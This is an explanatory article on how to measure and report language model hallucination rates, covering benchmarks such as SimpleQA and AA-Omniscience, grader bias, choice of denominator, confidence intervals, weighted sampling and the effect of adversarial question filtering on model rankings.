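# How to report factuality and hallucination rates of language models: sampling, graders and confidence intervals

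## What is a hallucination rate, and what can make it wrong?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Some of that text is false but usually reads as smoothly as the true parts. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) does. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's answers, or of the individual claims in them, that are false. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and customers can use them to choose between products.

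A hallucination rate comes from a benchmark, which is a set of questions or prompts, called items, and a method for judging the responses. Nobody can check everything a model will ever write, so a benchmark checks only a sample. The rate is therefore an estimate, and it can be wrong because of a fault in the measurement or by chance.

### One question, from item to percentage

In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The worked example in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) is the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. Its reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The reference answers to all the questions make up the answer key.

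A tester sends the question to the model, and a grader, which can be a person or a program, judges the response. SimpleQA's grader is itself a language model, a version of ChatGPT with written grading instructions. It receives the response and the reference answer and returns one of three labels. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, while "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, as is a response that names both men. A response that amounts to "I don't know", generally called an abstention, gets the label "not attempted".

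Even for a question this clear-cut, the labels depend on decisions that could have been made differently. Suppose the model names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored as well, but that it is not sure. Under OpenAI's rules, that response is incorrect despite the hedge, though another grader might accept it. If the model instead names Weghorst and gives the minutes of his goals, the response is correct. Taken literally, the rules would still make it correct if the minutes were wrong, because the reference answer doesn't include them.

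The tester repeats these steps for every item and counts the labels. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 22% of items correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 52%. OpenAI treats the 26% as the hallucination rate.

### Four kinds of factuality test

SimpleQA is the simplest kind of test, with short questions that each have one answer. Grading is easy because the grader only has to match a name, a date or a number against the answer key. But the test's scope is narrow, and OpenAI says nobody yet knows whether a model that does well on short answers also gets its facts right in long ones.

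Long answers need a different method, because no answer key could list everything that a biography might truthfully contain. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one that takes its prompts from two public benchmarks, FActScore and LongFact. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people, and LongFact asks for detailed accounts of particular objects or broad concepts. An older model, o3, went through each response and listed every factual claim relevant to the prompt. Further runs of o3 then checked the claims on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The result is a claim-level rate, the share of claims that are false. This type of grader can miss a claim or misjudge it.

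Other tests put the facts in the prompt. In FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, the model has to summarise a document, rephrase it or answer questions about it. The documents run to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 20,000 words, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact checking benchmark*, and the final score averages the verdicts of several grader models. Responses are graded on whether the supplied document supports everything in them, as Google DeepMind's *Evals* explains, rather than on whether they are true. A true sentence can therefore fail because the document does not support it, and a model that repeats a mistake in the document passes.

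Hallucination rates can differ greatly between these kinds of test. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarise documents, measures the share of summaries that contain a hallucination. GPT-5 scored 1.4% on that measure, as TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported. On SimpleQA without web access, OpenAI reported rates of 40% and 47% for the two main versions of GPT-5. Both results can be sound, because Vectara's test gives the model the facts, whereas SimpleQA requires it to recall obscure ones. OpenAI also chose most of the SimpleQA questions because an earlier model had got them wrong.

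The last kind of test takes its prompts from real use, because neither of the others resembles what people ordinarily type into a chatbot. For GPT-5, OpenAI used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and had a grader with web access check the responses for errors. It reported a claim-level rate and a response-level rate, the share of responses with at least one major error. For the reasoning version of GPT-5, the rate of false claims was 65% lower than o3's and the rate of responses with a major error was 78% lower, so the size of the improvement depends on what the tester counts.

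"Real use" can mean several things, however. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, both from 2026, on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI describes these as "not a representative slice" of its traffic, and in the Astra card it adds that error rates on them should be much higher than in everyday use. Such a test can still show which of two models handles hard cases better, but not how often ChatGPT is wrong.

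*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 251 of 800 query-response pairs from real conversations, or 31.4%. Of these, 157 conflicted with facts about the world, 85 with what the user had supplied, and 9 with the surrounding conversation. The rate reached 60% both for questions about mathematics and numbers and for questions about dates and times. A sample with a larger share of mathematics questions would therefore have produced a higher overall rate from the same models.

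There are other kinds besides these four. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) combines a document test and a recall test with questions about images and with tasks in which the model may use a search engine.

### Bias and chance variation

Suppose a model gives false answers to exactly 4% of all questions of a certain type. If a tester asks it 1,000 of these questions, chosen at random, on average 40 answers will be false and 960 will be correct.

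A grader that is too strict might catch every false answer but also reject 5% of the correct ones, perhaps because they give a nickname or a differently rounded number. That adds 48 wrongly flagged answers to the 40 real errors, so the tester counts 88 and publishes a rate of 8.8%, more than double the true rate. An error that pushes the result in the same direction every time is called bias.

Even with a perfect grader, the tester's measured rate can differ from the true rate. One random sample of 1,000 questions may include a few more hard ones and produce 47 hallucinations, while another may produce 33 with the same model and grader. This chance variation doesn't systematically push the measured rate up or down.

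The two respond quite differently to a bigger test:

| Number of items | Perfect grader | Grader that rejects 5% of sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0%, give or take 2.0 points | 8.8%, give or take 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 4.0%, give or take 0.6 points | 8.8%, give or take 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 4.0%, give or take 0.2 points | 8.8%, give or take 0.3 points |
| 100,000 | 4.0%, give or take 0.06 points | 8.8%, give or take 0.09 points |

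Adding questions reduces random sampling error, but it doesn't correct for a grader that is too strict. Such a grader's mistakes all push the hallucination rate up, so they don't cancel out as lucky and unlucky draws do. With a hundred times as many questions, the grader wrongly flags about a hundred times as many answers, and the measured rate converges on a value that is too high.

Graders make mistakes, and it can be hard to tell how often. When OpenAI had people independently assess claims that its GPT-5 grader had extracted, the people and the grader agreed on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. This is reassuring about the grader, but it casts some doubt on using human judgment as the standard for checking it.

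### Standard error and confidence interval

The "give or take" in the table has a name, the standard error: the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the value it estimates. For a simple proportion it takes one line to calculate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for items that are either right or wrong and that the tester has drawn independently:

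standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here p is the observed error rate and n is the number of items. With 40 errors in 1,000 answers, p is 0.04 and the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) = 0.0062, or 0.62 percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. Over many draws of a reasonably large number of items, the results form a bell curve around the true value, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. So the tester adds and subtracts 1.96 × 0.62 = 1.2 points and reports 4.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 5.2%. The 95% means that if a thousand testers each drew their own 1,000 questions and built an interval this way, around 950 of the intervals would contain the true rate. Any single interval either contains the true rate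 or doesn't, and the tester can't tell which.

The interval accounts only for random error. With 100,000 items, the strict grader in the example would produce an interval from 8.6% to 9.0%, even though the true rate is 4%. SimpleQA has a similar but smaller problem. At a hallucination rate of 40%, its 4,326 items give a margin of about 1.5 points either way, but OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the items are faulty, for instance because the question is ambiguous or websites disagree about the answer. At worst, those items could move the rate by about 3 points, twice the margin, and adding another 4,000 questions of the same quality would not reduce this error.

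### The questions on the test and the questions behind it

So far the "true rate" has meant the rate over all questions of a certain type, but it could also mean the rate on exactly the 1,000 items in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this distinction for accuracy. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the items in the test and generalized accuracy as performance on all the potential items that resemble them. The same distinction applies to hallucination rates.

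The uncertainty to report depends on whether the rate describes only the fixed test or estimates the rate for a wider population of questions. If a model always returns the same answer to the same prompt, the grader never errs, and 40 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the hallucination rate on the fixed test is exactly 4%, with no uncertainty. As an estimate for the wider population, the same 4% has a margin of error of 1.2 points, because the test questions are only a sample. Most models vary their answers from run to run, so the fixed-test rate also has some chance variation, but none of it comes from which questions were sampled.

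Most readers want the generalized figure. Someone choosing a model for a newsroom cares about the Weghorst question only because it represents thousands of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, observes that evaluators often treat benchmark questions as representative of a larger set. The fixed-test figure is the one needed to check whether this week's version of a model still answers the questions last week's version got right, or to determine which model scored highest on a given list.

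Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes benchmark items as draws from an unseen "question universe", and the confidence interval calculation relies on that assumption. People wrote SimpleQA's questions to a set of rules rather than drawing them from a list, so the population is whatever other questions the same people would have written under the same rules. A confidence interval around a SimpleQA result applies to that population, not to medical advice or summaries of contracts.

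### The choices behind a published rate

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement put the model's hallucination rate at 4.2%, then at 2%, then at 4.2% again, all within about a day, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported. To interpret any of these figures, a reader would have to know how OpenAI had made five choices:

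1. The definition: what counts as a hallucination, and out of what total.
2. The items: which questions or prompts, how many, and where they came from.
3. The test conditions: which version of the model, with what tools and settings, and with how much computing time per answer.
4. The grader: who or what assigned the labels, by which rules, and how often it errs.
5. The analysis: how the labels became a percentage, and what margin of error belongs to it.

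Each of these choices depends on the ones before it. Only the analysis produces a confidence interval, and the usual formula takes the definition, the conditions and the grader's labels as given.

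## A percentage of what? How the definition changes the rate

OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of all SimpleQA questions incorrectly, counting the 52% it declined to answer in the total. The rate rises to 54% (26 of every 48) if only the questions the model attempted are counted. It is 33% (26 of every 78) if the total includes the questions the model declined but excludes those it got right. All three figures come from the same answers and grader, and any of them could be reported as the "hallucination rate".

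### Three denominators for short answers

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, a the number of abstentions and N the number of questions. Some benchmarks also have a label for partially correct answers, and p is the number of those.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | i / N | 26% |
| questions answered right or wrong | i / (c + i) | 54% |
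| questions not answered correctly | i / (p + i + a) | 33% |

The number of false answers divided by the number of all questions shows how often someone who asks similar questions will receive a false answer. Someone who already has an answer needs the share of attempted questions instead, because it excludes abstentions. The share of questions not answered correctly shows how often the model makes something up instead of admitting that it lacks the right answer.

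Each rate also has a limitation. A model can lower its errors as a share of all questions by declining more often, even if it knows no more. A model that answers only the ten easiest questions may have a tiny error rate on attempted questions but be useless. If a model never answers, that rate is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. The third rate doesn't reflect how much the model knows, which causes most of the problems in the next example.

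### Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The model has no web access. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* that they instruct the model to answer only if it is confident and tell it that abstaining is better than being wrong.

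The grader labels each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that expresses uncertainty instead of giving an answer counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis calculates accuracy as c/N and the hallucination rate as i/(p + i + a), the third formula in the table. It also publishes a net score, 100 × (c − i)/N, which ranges from −100 to 100.

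Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, leads on two of these measures. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives it an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Since the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, those two figures are enough to work out the hallucination rate:

- Wrong answers: 79 − 67 = 12 per 100 questions
- Questions not answered correctly: 100 − 79 = 21 per 100
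- Hallucination rate: 12 / 21 = 57%

The result is approximate because the published figures are rounded. Accuracy could be anywhere between 78.5% and 79.5%, and the net score between 66.5 and 67.5, so the result could be anywhere from 51% (11/21.5) to 63% (13/20.5).

The same calculation works for the previous model, whose hallucination rate Artificial Analysis also published. On the original version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Per 100 questions, that implies 24 wrong answers among the 33 questions not answered correctly, a hallucination rate of 72.7%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 72.6% at the model's launch.

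The most accurate model on the benchmark has a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, although it answered only 12% of the questions wrongly. Of the answers it gave that were either right or wrong, about 13% were wrong. The 57% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, which were about a fifth of the total. A reader who takes it to mean that more than half of the model's answers are false overstates the error rate by a factor of more than four.

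*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the wrong denominator for the AA-Omniscience rate. It defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reports 54% accuracy and an 88% rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under that definition, the model would have been right or wrong on 142% of the questions. Artificial Analysis divides incorrect answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The figures fit with that denominator: 88% of the remaining 46% is about 40% wrong answers, and 54 minus 40 is close to the net score of 13 that the article also reports.

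The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes the rate as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts. This definition omits abstentions and, taken literally, would give a rate close to 100% for every model. The article is still right that a high rate is a sign of overconfidence, not ignorance. Even Artificial Analysis has been imprecise, describing Fable 5.1's 72.6% as the share of missed questions that the model attempted, although a partially correct answer is also an attempt. The model attempted 93.4% of all questions and got 67.2% right, so it attempted about 80% of the ones it missed.

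### When the lowest rate belongs to a small model

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates on v1.1, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. It is tiny by current standards, with about 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B once had the lowest rate on the original version of the benchmark, at 1%.

A model can achieve this while knowing very little. A model that answers 5 questions in 100 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines the other 87 has a hallucination rate of 8/95, or about 8%, far below Fable 5.2's 57%. But 8 of the 13 answers it gives are wrong, an error rate of 62%, compared with 13% for Fable 5.2. It would be a poor source of answers, though it might still work well in a larger system that looks up whatever the model declines to answer. Jackson and colleagues recommend reliable but less knowledgeable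 models for that purpose.

Real models show the same reversal. The table compares three of them on the benchmark's original 6,000 questions: Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2025; Gemini 3 Pro Preview; and Claude Fable 5, a much larger Anthropic model from 2026. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracies and hallucination rates.

| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Fable 5 |
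|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16% | 54% | 65% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 22% | 40% | 22% |
| Wrong, of questions answered right or wrong | 58% | 43% | 25% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 26% | 88% | 64% |
| Net score | −6 | 13 | 43 |

Haiku and Fable 5 gave almost exactly the same number of wrong answers, but Fable 5's hallucination rate is well over twice Haiku's by Artificial Analysis' definition. That definition divides wrong answers by all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and Fable 5 had far fewer of those because it knew much more. Dividing by attempted questions instead reverses the order, and Haiku has the worst rate of the three models. Fable 5 could therefore rank first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy and net score but 15th for avoiding hallucination when it came out, as DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reported.

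The shrinking denominator can also make the hallucination rate rise when a model improves. Suppose that, for every 100 questions asked, Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one that it now declines, and nothing else changed. It would still give 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, but the number it did not answer correctly would fall to 20, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Its net score would also rise, from 67 to 68, correctly reflecting the improvement.

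This affects Artificial Analysis' main ranking, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. In this example, the extra correct answers would add 0.10 points to the model's index score and the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.14, so the model would score slightly lower despite giving more correct answers and making no more mistakes. The effect is small, but it is a good reason not to treat the hallucination rate alone as a measure of quality.

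### What counts as partly wrong

Artificial Analysis includes partially correct answers in the denominator of its hallucination rate but not in the numerator, which lowers the rate. Fable 5.1 gave partially correct answers to about 2.4% of all questions. If Artificial Analysis had counted them as wrong, the model's hallucination rate would have been about 80% instead of 72.6%.

"Partial" has a different meaning in *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a benchmark of 827 Arabic questions on which people labeled the responses of 17 models. A "partial hallucination" there is a response that deals with the main question but adds invented facts, whereas a partial answer in AA-Omniscience is accurate but too vague. The answer that names Weghorst but gets the minutes of his goals wrong, which counts as correct under SimpleQA's rules, would be a partial hallucination by HalluScore's definition.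 A rate therefore needs a definition of its numerator as well as its denominator.

### Claims and whole responses

For long responses, the two main rates are:

claim-level rate = false claims / all claims checked

response-level rate = responses with at least one false claim / all responses

The percentage of responses with at least one false claim is usually higher than the percentage of claims that are false, and it grows with the length of the responses. If each claim has the same chance q of being false, independently of the others, a response with m claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. If q is 1%, this probability is 10% for a response with 10 claims, 26% for one with 30 and 63% for one with 100.

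OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reportedly gives error rates of about 0.8% per claim and 5.8% per response. By the formula, those rates are consistent if a response contains between seven and eight claims. But false claims tend to occur together, since a model that confuses two people with the same name will get the birthplace, employer and awards all wrong. The errors then fall in fewer responses, so the same two rates would imply more claims per response. Both rates are equally honest to report, but the per-claim rate matters more to a user who checks one sentence than to one who forwards the whole answer to a client and needs the per-response rate.

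Response-level rates often count only serious errors, which can change a comparison between models. GPT-5's error rate, for example, was 65% lower than o3's for claims and 78% lower for responses. If the two models had written equally long responses with independent errors, and both rates had counted the same errors, the improvement for responses could not have been larger than the one for claims, so at least one of these conditions didn't hold. GPT-5 may have made fewer claims per response, for example, or cut major errors by more than minor ones, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

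The claim-level rate depends on how responses are combined. Suppose one response has 2 false claims out of 40 and another has 1 out of 2. Pooling all the claims gives 3/42, or 7%, while averaging the two responses' rates, 5% and 50%, gives 27.5%. Pooling gives long responses more weight, and a model can lower the pooled rate, but not the response-level rate, by padding its answers with safe, obvious statements.

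### Scores that combine knowledge and error

Because a single error rate can reward silence, several benchmarks combine errors and correct answers in one number. For SimpleQA, OpenAI used an F-score. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of that benchmark with 1,000 questions, kept the same measure. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly, c/N, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, c/(c + i). A harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays close to the lower of its two values. Here it simplifies to:

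F = 2c / (N + c + i)

A model that never answers gets an F-score of zero, as it probably should. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the score is 44/148, or 30%.

However, the F-score does little to discourage guessing. A model that answered all 100 questions and got 30 right would also have an F-score of 30%, although it would give 70 false answers where gpt-5-thinking-mini gives 26. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is correct, 2 to the numerator, so an attempt raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is greater than F/2. gpt-5-thinking-mini would therefore raise its expected score by answering any question it has more than a 15% chance of getting right. The threshold never goes above 50%, even for a nearly perfect model.

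AA-Omniscience's net score separates those two models, giving −4 to gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA result and −40 to the model that attempts everything. The score follows a suggestion in SimpleQA to give 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention, and a penalty for a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience sets the penalty at 1, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model's answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

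A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original test, because only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that it rarely arises in practice, since even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

### Does right-or-wrong scoring cause hallucination?

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. They report accuracy, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep hallucinating. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so a developer who trains and selects models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

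Models with the same accuracy can give different numbers of wrong answers. In AA-Omniscience's first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high reasoning) tied for the highest accuracy, 39%. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which works out at about 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. A leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked both above Claude 4.1 Opus, which had 36% accuracy but only about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions and came first on net score.

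Kalai and colleagues don't think more hallucination tests will fix this while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want the scoring of those benchmarks changed. Current practice is mixed. For example, the Intelligence Index gives a 5% weight to avoiding hallucination, but it also gives 10% to HLE-Diamond, a test of expert-level questions that doesn't penalize wrong guesses.

The argument's claim about expected scores is correct and follows from simple arithmetic. It is harder to establish how strongly benchmark scores shape what developers train for. Developers also have customers who dislike false answers, and gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on more than half of SimpleQA even though the accuracy metric gives no credit for abstaining.

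Exam boards dealt with the same problem long before language models. Until 2016 the SAT, an American university admissions test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. A student who guessed blindly gained an average of 1/5 of a point from right answers and lost 4/5 × 1/4 = 1/5 from wrong ones, so blind guessing made no difference on average. A student who could rule out two options did gain, on average, by guessing among the other three.

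The SAT's penalty follows from the number of options, but SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience questions have no options. A blind guess at a name or a date is almost never right, so even a tiny penalty would make blind guessing pointless. The size of the penalty has to reflect a judgment of how bad a false answer is compared with no answer. With a penalty of w points, answering raises the expected score when the model's chance of being right is greater than w/(1 + w). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

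The main objection to penalty scoring is that any choice of w is a value judgement, and it can decide which model wins. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right and 23.8% wrong, and its predecessor Fable 5 got 65.4% right and 22.0% wrong. With a penalty of 1, both score 43.4. Fable 5.1 scores higher with any smaller penalty, and Fable 5 scores higher with any larger one. Assuming the test questions resemble their own, someone answering pub quiz questions should prefer Fable 5.1, and someone checking drug doses should prefer Fable 5. Artificial Analysis uses a much harsher rule for Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, where a task with any material hallucination scores zero.

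The objection is sound, but it applies just as much to accuracy, which sets the penalty at zero and so treats a false answer as no worse than an admission of ignorance. Few users would agree. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because it will lose 3 points for a mistake. This makes the value judgement visible, and a tester can run the benchmark at several thresholds to see whether the model adjusts.

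### The counts to publish

Readers will disagree about denominators and penalties, so a report should give the counts so they can calculate the version they need. For short answers, that means the number of questions and the number of responses with each label. Artificial Analysis published enough about Fable 5.1 to reconstruct these counts. Of 6,000 responses, roughly 4,030 were correct, 140 partially correct, 1,430 incorrect and 400 not attempted. Anyone can calculate every short-answer rate and score in this section from those four numbers. In the Fable 5.2 example, which gives only accuracy and net score, readers can work out the number of wrong answers but not how the remaining 9% of questions divide between partial answers and abstentions.

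Long responses need a different set:

- the number of responses, and how many made no checkable claims
- the number of claims checked, and how many the grader marked true, false or unsure
- the number of responses with at least one false claim, and separately with at least one major error, along with the definition of "major"
- the number of claims and of false claims in each response, preferably as a data file, so that readers can calculate both the pooled rate and the average per response

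Claims marked unsure need their own count because the rate depends on how testers treat them. If a grader marks 900 claims true, 40 false and 60 unsure, the claim-level rate is 4.0% if the unsure claims count only in the denominator, 4.3% if they are excluded and 10.0% if they count as false.

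## Which questions are asked, and what do they stand for?

Even with a full set of counts, a reader has to know how the tester chose the questions to estimate a model's error rate in ordinary use. A model could have an error rate of 4% on questions about capital cities and 40% on questions about minor painters, and neither figure would give its error rate on the questions people ordinarily ask a chatbot.

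### Populations, lists and samples

The target population is the full set of questions that a tester wants to draw conclusions about, such as every factual question that people asked a chatbot in October. To sample from it, the tester needs a list of those questions, called a sampling frame. The company's log of that month's prompts could serve as the frame. If the log excludes users who opted out of data collection, the results apply only to the remaining users' questions.

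In a simple random sample, every question on the list has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the tester divides the list into groups (strata), such as medicine, law and sport, and draws at random within each one. This ensures enough questions from small but important groups. A convenience sample consists of whatever questions are easy to get, such as old exam papers or questions that hired writers think up. Because each question's chance of selection is unknown, the tester cannot calculate how far a convenience sample is likely to be from the population.

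Most factuality benchmarks are closer to convenience samples than to random samples, because no list of all short factual questions exists. For SimpleQA, OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write questions whose answers would not change over time. The questions reflect the writers' habits. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, nearly 3% of the benchmark, and about a third of all questions ask for a date.

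The questions in AA-Omniscience were chosen more deliberately. Jackson and colleagues picked six domains that together account for 44% of US wages, and took the facts from authoritative publications, using the latest versions where possible. This ties the benchmark to paid work, but a domain's share of wages isn't the same as its share of the questions people ask chatbots. All the questions are in English and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the results may not hold for a question about German tax law.

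### Weighting a hard sample back to ordinary use

If hard questions are rare in ordinary use, a random sample will contain few of them. A tester can deliberately include more than their share and correct for it afterwards:

estimated rate = W₁ × r₁ + W₂ × r₂ + …

Here W is a stratum's share of ordinary use, and r is the error rate the tester measured in that stratum. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose 95% of the questions put to a chatbot are routine and 5% concern obscure details. The tester draws 500 of each:

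| | Share of ordinary use | Questions tested | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Obscure | 5% | 500 | 200 | 40% |

The model gave 205 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, a raw error rate of 20.5%, which is correct for this set of questions but doesn't describe what users experience. The model's error rate was 1% on the group of questions that makes up 95% of ordinary use and 40% on the group that makes up the other 5%. The estimated error rate in ordinary use is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%, about a seventh of the raw rate.

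The extra obscure questions do not make the estimate less precise here. To get the standard error of a weighted estimate, the tester multiplies each stratum's standard error by its share, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. The result is 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for a simple random sample of 1,000 questions from the same population.

The standard error doesn't account for mistakes in the shares. If obscure questions make up 10% of ordinary use instead of 5%, the estimate rises from 2.95% to 4.9% without any change in the model's answers. Estimating the shares well usually requires usage logs, which developers have but most outside testers don't.

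Weighting also can't make up for a stratum the tester left out. Suppose the tester had asked only the 500 obscure questions. These contribute 2 percentage points to the overall rate (5% of 40%), but the routine questions could contribute anything from 0 to 95, so the overall rate could be between 2% and 97%. A reader who tries to infer everyday reliability from a benchmark that keeps only hard questions has the same problem.

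### Questions chosen because models got them wrong

SimpleQA comes close to being such a benchmark. By 2024 the best models did so well on older question sets that their scores were too similar to rank them. OpenAI therefore required that most of the new questions cause a hallucination in one of its own models, GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the finished benchmark correctly.

The Decoder (2024) at first misread scores like this one and published a correction two days later, explaining that the low scores reflected particularly challenging questions, not the models' overall capabilities. The correction says each question had stumped at least one GPT-4 model, whereas OpenAI wrote "most questions" and also named GPT-3.5. On either account, a score of 38.2% doesn't mean that GPT-4o got most everyday factual questions wrong.

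AA-Omniscience is easy to misread in the same way. When Jackson and colleagues announced it in November 2025, they wrote at the top of the announcement that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, and added the qualifier "when given a difficult question" only further down.

These questions are deliberately difficult. A program that runs on GPT-5 wrote them from the source texts, filtered out similar or ambiguous ones and revised others. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020. Jackson and colleagues then tried every question on models from many developers and used the results to make sure the final set was hard enough. They also warn that GPT-5's wording might bias the results in favour of other models in the GPT-5 family.

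Benchmarks like this have to change as models improve. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original set of 6,000 questions with version 1.1, which has 3,000. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and updated questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. Most models' net scores fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change in questions, "not model regression".

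The effect depends on the measure. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 4,030 of the original 6,000 questions correctly and 1,430 incorrectly. Suppose Artificial Analysis had removed 2,000 questions that this model got right and changed nothing else:

| Fable 5.1 | All 6,000 questions | After removing 2,000 it got right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67% | 51% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 24% | 36% |
| Net score | 43 | 15 |
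| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 73% | 73% |

The last row, Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate, stays the same because its denominator excludes correct answers. The actual revision also added and repaired questions, so hallucination rates could still shift between the versions. Artificial Analysis says that scores on the two are not directly comparable. The 12-point gap between Fable 5.1's accuracy of 67% on the old version and Fable 5.2's 79% on the new one therefore doesn't measure the improvement between the models. If the new version is harder for both, the gap understates the improvement.

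### What a filter does to the models behind it

Selecting questions because a model failed them puts that model at a disadvantage, which can change the ranking. The problem would be small if the selection lowered every model's score but left the ranking the same.

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each answer 800 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and their errors overlap on 100 questions. If the tester keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% on the finished benchmark. B, which got 100 of those 200 right, scores 50%.

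In practice the gap is smaller, because a model that got a question wrong during filtering may get it right when the tester asks again. SimpleQA's rule was also looser, since a question could qualify even if only GPT-3.5 got it wrong. Both help explain why GPT-4o got 38.2% right on questions meant to be hard for it.

Filtering with several models spreads the disadvantage among them but doesn't remove it. If the tester keeps all 300 questions that either A or B got wrong, each of the two gets 100 right and scores 33%, which is fair between them. A third model, C, which also answered 800 of the 1,000 questions correctly but wasn't used for filtering, scores at least 33%. It scores exactly that if all 200 questions it got wrong are among the 300, and more if any are not.

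*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) gives a general version of this result for benchmarks that keep the questions few models on a panel can solve. A panel member scores no higher on the questions kept with its own vote than on those kept when an outside model votes in its place, provided the tester scores the same answers that counted as votes. This is because a model's vote matters only when the other votes leave a question on the borderline, and the question is then kept only if the model gets it wrong.

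In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues measured the effect with 18 models. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of separate training items, then repeatedly discarded the test items that most of the classifiers got right. They used four datasets, including MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%.

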